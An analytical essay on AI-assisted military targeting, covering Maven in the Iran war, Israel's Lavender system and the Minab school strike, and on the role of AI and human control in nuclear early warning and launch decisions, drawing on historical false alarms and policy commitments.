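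How much Maven contributes also depends on the type of target. Forces pick *deliberate* targets in advance, sometimes by years, and find *dynamic* ones during the fighting. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military's AI was mostly meant to help with unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had built much of the list of fixed sites over decades.

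### How much faster, and who measured it

The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that, by the corps' own assessment, about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting operation that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is between an exercise and a war two decades earlier, so it cannot isolate the effect of the software. The corps also set a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

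Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines in the Iran war "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he credited the growing use of these systems with cutting the time to "synchronize targeting" in the Middle East from weeks to hours. He did not explain how either figure was measured or which steps it covered.

The two claims may describe different things. A search for the nearest aircraft with a suitable bomb could well take seconds, while agreeing on a day's targets among several headquarters takes hours. If the figure in seconds includes human review, there was hardly any review; otherwise, it covers only the machine's share of the work, and the whole process takes longer.

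Stanley also said in a sworn declaration that the military used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. Measuring any gain from the software would require comparing this figure with one from a similar campaign that did not use it.

The public figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, as cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has changed a great deal since then, and newer versions are probably much better. But at 60% accuracy, a system that labelled 1,000 objects in a few seconds would leave people with about 400 wrong labels to find.

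US officials had acknowledged using the technology in combat before the Iran war. In February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. An official at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, later said machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes.

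### Lavender

The most serious allegations about rushed approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

The officers described a system called Lavender that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were correctly identified. The sources said the army then allowed officers to rely on the lists without independently examining the evidence behind each name. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing,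 mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

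The dispute is partly about words, because a database that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group does much of what the military denied. It is also about practice, since the military described what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what they say happened. A 20-second check may have been common even where the rules required a longer one. Records of how long each review took could settle this, but neither side has published any.

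If the officers are right, the check was also badly matched to the likely mistakes. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 wrong names. Confirming that the target was male could reveal that a woman was carrying a marked phone, but not that a man on the list was a police officer or had the same nickname as a militant. (The 37,000 were people the system marked, not people the army attacked, so the figure says nothing directly about deaths.)

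Some later commentary treats the targeting systems used in Gaza and Iran as the same. In March 2026 Common Dreams quoted an expert who repeated the 20-second figure and the 10% error rate, and added that "those same systems" were now running over Iran. Neither the officers' accounts of Gaza nor American officials' statements about Maven support that claim.

### The war against Iran

Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment used the word "scale" to describe what was new about the war, particularly the use of Maven.

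Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot, and when (Chatham House, 2026). President Trump told Time magazine in April that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions (Good Morning America, 2026).

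Nobody has produced evidence that Maven fired a weapon in Iran without a person's approval. It is less clear what that approval involved, and even members of the committees that oversee the military disagree about how far to rely on assurances of human control. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Republican congressman Rob Wittman was confident that a human was in the loop during strikes. His colleague Kelly pointed out that Congress had set no clear legal framework for using AI in lethal operations.

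Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the government barred the company from military work. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that such "red lines" set a very low bar, because they rule out weapons that act without people but not the software that already helps people select, rank and validate targets. Anthropic's red lines allowed Claude's use in Maven.

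### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, roughly an hour after the bombing began, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent. The Associated Press found that the missile was American and that the strike was the deadliest reported in the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

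The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times analysis reported by Futurism. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. The building was reviewed several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its database entry. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times for this account, adds that the images used for targeting were seven years old.

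The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the table relies on officials and journalists.

| | What they have reported | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | The target database still listed the school as a military site | Why several reviews failed to correct the entry |
| Human review | CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war | Whether anyone ordered the optional vetting, and what the last check before the strike covered |
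| AI | The military used Maven widely in the campaign | Whether Maven or Claude proposed, ranked or processed this target |

The evidence on AI is the weakest. Unnamed officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and called it "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed human analysts. But they were largely describing how the military normally handles such a target, which doesn't show how it handled this one. Normally, analysts choose the target in advance, lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. In summarizing CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, Klare mentions an AI-generated target list and inadequate human supervision, but says any role for AI is unclear. CENTCOM declined to comment on AI when the Inquirer asked.

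Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The school appeared in an internet search and on a list of Iranian businesses, and newer satellite images showed a separate entrance and new walls. Software that compared the target list with such sources could have raised a warning. Ramos, the former Ranger officer who authorised fire on his own men's position, similarly argues that a system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in his case. These arguments support using AI to check targets against other information, but software that ranks targets from the same old database would repeat its error more quickly.

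If the reports about the 2019 note are right, the military had almost seven years to connect the two systems or copy the note across, so time pressure does not explain why it never reached the target database. The investigation should still establish whether the pace of the first day made a last check less likely.

CENTCOM received the independent inquiry's findings in April, according to the CNN story. In May Cooper told a House committee that the full investigation was nearly finished and promised an unclassified version (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. No public version had appeared by early December.

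### Approval and control

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that does not write laws, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts and the Institute for Innovative Governance. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

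Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes militaries using AI to help choose targets, select the kind of force and judge whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable. If one system helps with all three, the person approving a strike may depend on it for the target's identity, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian deaths. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality".

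Advocates of a legal standard want to set conditions for approving a target. In a June letter to Congress published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, three signatories asked for a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This requirement is similar to the time test for nuclear operators, but the signatories did not propose a number of minutes or a way to test a crew.

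Before the hearing, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff left much of their intelligence unexamined because they had too few analysts. On this view, AI lets commanders base their decisions on more evidence.

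Votel's point is strong. A slow human process that ignores most of the available intelligence does not guarantee care, and the Minab database shows how long an error can go uncorrected in such a process. But Deptula's distinction mainly concerns authority, while the critics worry about time and information. Software with no authority can still determine what happens if the people overseeing it accept nearly everything it suggests. Deptula calls appropriate human judgment "the standard that matters", but that standard leaves open how anyone would know that a commander had exercised it.

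### Minutes per target

The time available for a review follows from three numbers:

minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each can spend reviewing per day ÷ targets per day.

The 2,000 targets in 96 hours average 500 a day, and the 13,000 in 38 days average about 340. The military has not published the number of reviewers, so the table shows results for three possible numbers, assuming that each reviewer spends eight hours a day only on review and that each target gets one review.

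| Targets per day | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | 14 minutes | 28 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 500 | 10 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 48 minutes |

These times may be too short for the start of the war, because the military chose many fixed targets in advance and could have spread that work over months. They may be too long for later in the war. If an analyst and a lawyer both have to examine every target, the time for each examination halves. It halves again if the software proposes two targets for every one the military strikes, because people also have to read the rejected proposals.

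At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve all 500 in under three hours. At 20 minutes per target, the same work would need 21 people. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 2% of the proposed targets are wrong, a 20-minute review finds 80% of the mistakes, and a one-minute review finds 20%. The 20-minute reviews would miss 2 wrong targets a day and the one-minute reviews would miss 8. Over 38 days, the longer reviews would result in 76 mistaken strikes instead of 304, but would require about 20 more reviewers.

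An air campaign on this scale could surely add 20 reviewers, even if trained ones are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. For fixed targets, a shortage of review time therefore results at least partly from earlier choices about staff and training. Extra reviewers would not help when a mobile launcher is about to move.

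The calculation also assumes that reviewers find more mistakes when they have more time. They will not if they spend the 20 minutes rereading an outdated database entry. Checking a recent satellite image and a public map for ten minutes could reveal more mistakes than studying the original file for an hour.

### How to tell whether a review was real

A signature on a target list shows that somebody approved it. To determine whether the approval made any difference, an outside body would need records that the Pentagon has not released and may not keep. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

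Rejection rates are the easiest measure to collect, but interpreting them requires an independent estimate of how many proposals were wrong. A reviewer who has approved 500 targets in a row may be approving them without scrutiny, or may have received 500 good targets. If an audit finds mistakes in 4% of proposals and reviewers rejected only 0.4%, they caught at most a tenth of the mistakes.

Time logs would show how long each review lasted and whether reviews got shorter as the target list grew. The shortest reviews are more informative than the median, since a headquarters could have a median review time of ten minutes and still approve a quarter of its targets in 20 seconds each. Logs should also record what the reviewer opened, because a long review time may only mean that the reviewer left a file on the screen. A reviewer who opened the previous week's satellite image probably checked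 something.

In exercises, the military could also plant known mistakes in the target list, such as a school still labeled as a military site, and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure their performance directly, before anyone is hurt. Reviewers might be more careful in an exercise than in the third week of a war, so the test should use tired reviewers and a realistic workload.

After real strikes, auditors could examine a random sample of targets, including those nobody has complained about. If they checked 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%, which could still mean up to 130 wrong targets out of 13,000. Abraham's sources described an audit of this kind in Gaza, which shows that an army can carry one out during a war. But it tested the software's list, not the reviewers, and the sources said the army used the result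 to justify less scrutiny of each person.

In May 2026 the DoW Inspector General (2026) found that Pentagon offices had stopped funding the data platform for the department's programme to reduce civilian harm, stopped holding the programme's steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of its staff. As a result, the department may not be complying with a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires. An official told The Intercept (2026) that CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

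That month Cooper told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", referring to the Minab investigation. The number of investigations does not show how many strikes went wrong. Another official quoted by The Intercept expected hundreds of cases from Iran. If there were 300 and the remaining specialist needed a week for each, they would take about six years to finish.

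## Nuclear launch decisions

When a president is warned that nuclear missiles may be on their way, the missiles would land within about half an hour, and several people have to do their work before the president can decide anything. Adding people cannot give the president more time, whereas more reviewers would have let American officers spend longer checking each target in Iran.

### From detection to launch

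The United States watches for missile attacks with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track the missiles later in flight. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, assesses the data. If the data might show an attack, officers hold a telephone conference, adding more senior people as the threat looks more serious, and finally the president. If the president decides to launch, the order goes to the crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers.

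The table divides up the flight time of about 30 minutes given in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. The other figures come mostly from Cold War false alarms, and the last row is an assumption.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0 to 5 | Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning |
| Assessment | 2 to 8 | NORAD's response to false alarms in 1979 and 1980 |
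| Conference | 1 to 5 | A conference call in March 1980 |
| Presidential decision | 3 to 7 | A figure that White House staff used at the time |
| Transmission and launch | 2 to 5 | Assumed |

The total is 8 to 30 minutes. The steps partly overlap, and today's equipment is probably faster, but at 30 minutes the missiles would launch just as the enemy's warheads landed.

A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast leaves far less time. Early radars gave three to seven minutes' warning of such missiles, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wondered "how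 to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The half-hour flight time of incoming missiles is a deadline only for a president who wants to launch before they land. American land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so an attack could destroy them. In the late 1970s, American war plans added an option called *launch under attack*, in which the president fires these missiles while the enemy's are still in the air. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate hours or days later. Bombers can take off on a warning and return if it was false. The deadline therefore comes largely from the decision to rely on missiles in silos.

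Submarines reduce the time pressure but do not remove it, because an attack might kill the president or cut communications with the forces. The United States has prepared for this with airborne command posts and a legal order of succession, and has at times authorized commanders to act on their own.

### False alarms in 1979 and 1980

The warning system picks up many things that are not attacks. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to equipment, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. The next stage, the *threat assessment conference*, brings in officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater list only four of these. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth. By October 1980 nobody had called a *missile attack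 conference*, the stage that includes the president.

One of the four threat assessment conference calls took place in March 1980, after the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine for training. One missile's possible impact area included part of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told Brzezinski that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended four minutes later, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Soviet territory.

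During a false alarm on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers then checked the raw satellite data and called the radar stations. Neither showed any missiles. The false data had run for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

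According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. The Archive's account corrects the usual explanation, which Forden repeats, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev read about the incident and wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

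Seven months later, on the night of 3 June 1980, a chip failed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the sequence of events.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, show 2 missiles and soon 200 |
| under 2 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
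| 6 | The same screens show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens begin to show 200 missiles |
| shortly afterwards | They show 220 more, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| 32 | A threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The bomber alert ends |

The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The separate satellite and radar indicators on their display boards were blank. The numbers also followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts.

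NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to check the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because their data took another route, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts. On 6 June, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages.

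Starting the engines on such weak evidence was sensible, because a needless start wastes some fuel and sleep, while a bomber still on the ground when the warheads land is lost. Calling the president should require better evidence, and launching should require better evidence still, because a mistake does more harm at each step. Starting engines also carries some risk. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, and a US defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

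Robert Gates, later defence secretary, told a well-known story about one of these alarms. He wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The calls probably came during the June alarm, as Kimball (2019) says, although the National Security Archive dated them to 9 November 1979. The June alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and produced numbers similar to those in the story, whereas Forden puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning. If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president when the duty officers already thought the warning was false.

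Brown told Carter that there would be more false alarms but that "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster. The people performed well on both occasions. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, finds this too reassuring, because the same screens might have led more nervous officers to do more during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether staff busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed.

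### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service the year before falsely reported the launch of several American missiles. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up, causing high clouds to reflect sunlight into the satellite's sensor.

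Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the monitoring bunker, decided the alarm was false and did not report it as an attack. He had heard many times that an American attack would be massive, and he later explained that people "don't start it with only five missiles". Forden thinks each alarm in this period probably lasted less than ten minutes.

Petrov has become known as the man who saved the world, but there are reasons to doubt that everything depended on him. Soviet leaders could have ordered immediate retaliation if he had reported an attack, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction*, but Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had to accept the report, and the country's leaders would have had to act on it. Forden suggests that the command may not have wanted to start a war on data from a new system. The radars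 around the Soviet Union's borders would also have shown no attack. Much of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own interviews.

Petrov's judgement still mattered because it stopped a false report before it reached others who would have had less time to decide. Luck mattered too, because he relied on the small number of missiles reported. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches.

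### How much a warning proves

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false warnings of an event that almost never happens. Let *a* be the chance of a real attack on any given day, and *f* the chance that a sensor gives a false alarm that day. If the sensor never misses an attack, the chance that a warning is real is about

a / (a + f).

If, for illustration, the chance of an attack is one in a million per day and a sensor gives one false alarm a year, making the daily false-alarm rate *f* 1/365, then the chance that a warning is real is about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,700.

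If a second sensor, just as good as the first and fully independent of it, also gives a warning on the same day, the chance of a real attack rises to about 12%, because the chance of two false alarms on one day is only *f*², or about 1 in 133,000. This is still far below the 90% threshold that applies if a needless launch would do nine times as much harm as a missed one.

If the second warning comes within ten minutes of the first, as it should in a real attack, the chance that the attack is real rises much further, to about 95%. Two independent false alarms are very unlikely to occur so close together.

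These results depend on the sensors being independent. If a shared fault also sets off the second sensor in one of every hundred false alarms, the chance of attack after two warnings ten minutes apart falls from 95% to 3.5%.

Warning sources meant to be independent often fail together for ordinary reasons, such as a shared component or shared data. In June 1980, screens at several command posts reported missiles because of false numbers that all came through one component. In November 1979, the same test data reached all the screens. Both times, officers discovered the error by bypassing the shared computers and checking the satellites and radars directly. An enemy who broke into the network could try to corrupt the satellite and radar data at the same time.

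Two sensors can also be independent, work perfectly and still mislead people, because they detect rockets but not the reason for a launch. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a submarine-launched missile that might blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase that links Russia's president to his military advisers. A second radar would have detected the same rocket. Russia's satellites were more useful because they monitored a different place, the American missile fields, and detected no launches there.

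The result also depends on the starting estimate of the chance of attack. If that chance were 1 in 1,000 per day in a severe crisis, the same single warning would have about a 27% chance of being real. This arithmetic underlies Sagan's worry. Leaders can reasonably take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but the sensor is no more reliable than before, and a false alarm becomes much more dangerous.

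### Perimeter and the case for an American version

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so in the 1980s they built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. They could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles across the country.

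In these accounts, Perimeter was therefore not fully automatic, because it kept the officers in the bunker in the loop, though not the political leaders. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the Soviet Union made this choice because it had no clear line of succession and its civilian leaders and military did not trust each other enough to delegate. Other countries, he notes, deal with the loss of a leader by naming successors or by giving commanders authority in advance.

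A system like Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous. It waited for explosions, which are much harder to mistake than warnings on a screen, and a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on doubtful evidence. But a nuclear accident during a communications failure could also meet the system's conditions. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Perimeter, was uneasy that it relied on so much automation and gave so much power to a few people. It may still exist in some form, but Russia has not released the records that would show whether it does.

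Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own "dead hand" (recounted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*). They say hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could arrive with so little warning that the president would die or lose contact before deciding. In their view, an enemy that knew retaliation would follow anyway would gain nothing by striking the leadership first.

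Nearly all scholars who have written about this, including those fairly optimistic about automation, think taking people out of the decision is a substantial risk. An automated system could fail, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX, but with no pilot to switch it off. Enemies could hack it to start a war or to prevent retaliation. If it used machine learning, it would have to learn from simulations, since there are no data on nuclear wars. The United States also needs such a system less than the Soviet Union did, because it has a legal line of succession and has been willing to delegate launch authority. A country with submarines at sea could address the same fear with much less risk by making its communications with them more robust.

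### An experiment on automated threats

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not easily use the system to intimidate anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz tested what might happen if a leader announced such a system to get away with an invasion.

Threatening a nuclear-armed country is hard because both sides know that carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, since only the other driver can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer could give a country the same advantage, if its opponent knows that the country can no longer back down.

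In the experiment's scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will automatically launch a nuclear strike if Russia's warning sensors detect a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is switched on. Participants estimated how likely Russia would be to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and stated whether Britain should join the attack.

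| Sample | Estimated chance of nuclear use | Willingness to attack anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance |
| 117 British members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% either way | About 9 points lower with automation |

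Each member of the public read only one version. The second survey dropped the explicit statement that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. The members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order because there were too few to divide into groups.

Automation did not make the MPs think a nuclear strike was more likely, but it made them less willing to risk one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, or that they thought an automated threat would make it easier to explain backing down to voters. Unlike automation, the explicitness of the threat did affect its credibility. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), shows that MPs found a vaguer Russian threat less credible, at about 34%.

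In the first survey, automation also raised the public's estimate of the risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. This is a drawback for most purposes, but it could help someone who wants to frighten an opponent. The MPs showed no such difference.

The results suggest only that an automated threat might give a government some extra leverage. Nobody in the study faced a real crisis, and the scenario removed the hardest question by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on, when a real government might well suspect a bluff. If the threat were real, Russia would have connected its weapons to the kind of sensors that registered sunlight as missiles in 1983. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend that any country do this.

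### Commitments to human control

Governments have made a series of statements since 2022 that seem to rule out automated launch. The Arms Control Association has collected them.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
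| November 2024 | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2026 | India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" |

Schwartz and Horowitz remarked that Russia had made no such pledge, but their remark predates Russia's statement in its report to the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

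The US Congress adopted its own version in Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI must not weaken an existing rule requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. This requirement applies after the president has decided. If the president ordered a launch because software had wrongly detected an attack and recommended launching, people would still carry out the order by hand, which would satisfy the part of Section 1638 that the Arms Control Association quotes.

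The promises that mention "informing" decisions also cover the warning and advice that come before a decision, but they require only that a person be involved. An officer who reads an AI system's assessment and passes it on is involved, even without the time or data to check it. None of the commitments defines how much the officer must know, and the major nuclear powers are not holding talks about it. In the Arms Control Association's August 2026 newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), the association's director calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

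On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of AI in *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The resolution, which is not legally binding, calls for human control and oversight of these systems, including those that use AI, and urges the nuclear powers to publish policies to that effect. It also asks for a common understanding of the problem and for confidence-building measures.

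The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that an assembly committee had approved the text in November by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

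Russia thought the General Assembly should not take up the issue until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution left out the possible benefits of AI in these systems. Pakistan objected that it left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command and control.

The three Western governments' stated objection suggests that they are willing to promise that a person will decide, but want to stay free to use AI in the steps before the decision. This would explain their votes, despite their earlier promise of human involvement in informing and executing nuclear decisions.

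### Would AI give leaders more time?

Long expects AI to be useful in early warning because it could quickly combine infrared and radar data with records of past launches and intelligence about the enemy's forces. He thinks the added risk of a false alarm is modest, since the existing system is already semi-automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. AI could also detect a sensor that is behaving oddly. Such monitoring might have found the faulty chip in 1980 before its output reached the bomber crews.

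If AI cut the assessment from eight minutes to two and everything else stayed the same, a president with five minutes to decide would have eleven. The extra time would come where it is most useful. The arrival of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline, so a faster assessment leaves more of the half hour for the decision. On a battlefield, by contrast, a commander may use time saved by a machine to strike sooner.

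The president would get those six minutes only if nobody needed that time to check the system's output. Officers in 1980 could see within moments that the satellite and radar indicators were blank. Officers using a neural network could not check its 97% confidence in the same way, and they might accept the figure because it looks objective. RSIS also warns that these systems would have little real data to learn from, and that an enemy could tamper with that data.

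A speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 raised a more basic objection, that delay can calm a crisis. While officials wait for a message or argue about an assessment, they can talk to the other side. If a confident warning arrives in the third minute instead of the tenth, leaders may feel they should decide sooner, even though the missiles will not land any sooner.

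Fewer false alarms would not justify a quick launch. If AI reduced them from one a year to one every ten years, the chance that a single warning was real would rise from 0.04% to about 0.4% in the earlier example, so a second source would still be essential. Feeding both sensors into one model and showing people only the result would be a mistake, because a fault in that model would affect both sources. It would be safer to keep the separate satellite and radar displays and use AI as an additional check.

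Automating advice to the president is riskier. American presidents already have a binder of nuclear options, known as the Black Book. Long imagines putting the same pages on a tablet, then adding software that suggests what the president may want to know, and finally having it recommend what to do. That last step would give the machine a part in the decision, even though each change may look small.

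In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) argues that military planners should use AI to predict how an enemy would react. In one of his examples, a model estimates that if the United States destroyed a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, there would be a 10% chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2% chance on Hawaii. Peters insists that people must decide and that the model should be one input among several. But nobody has the records to test such percentages. A president with five minutes to decide could not tell whether the 2% should be 20%, though planners with a month could at least debate the estimates.

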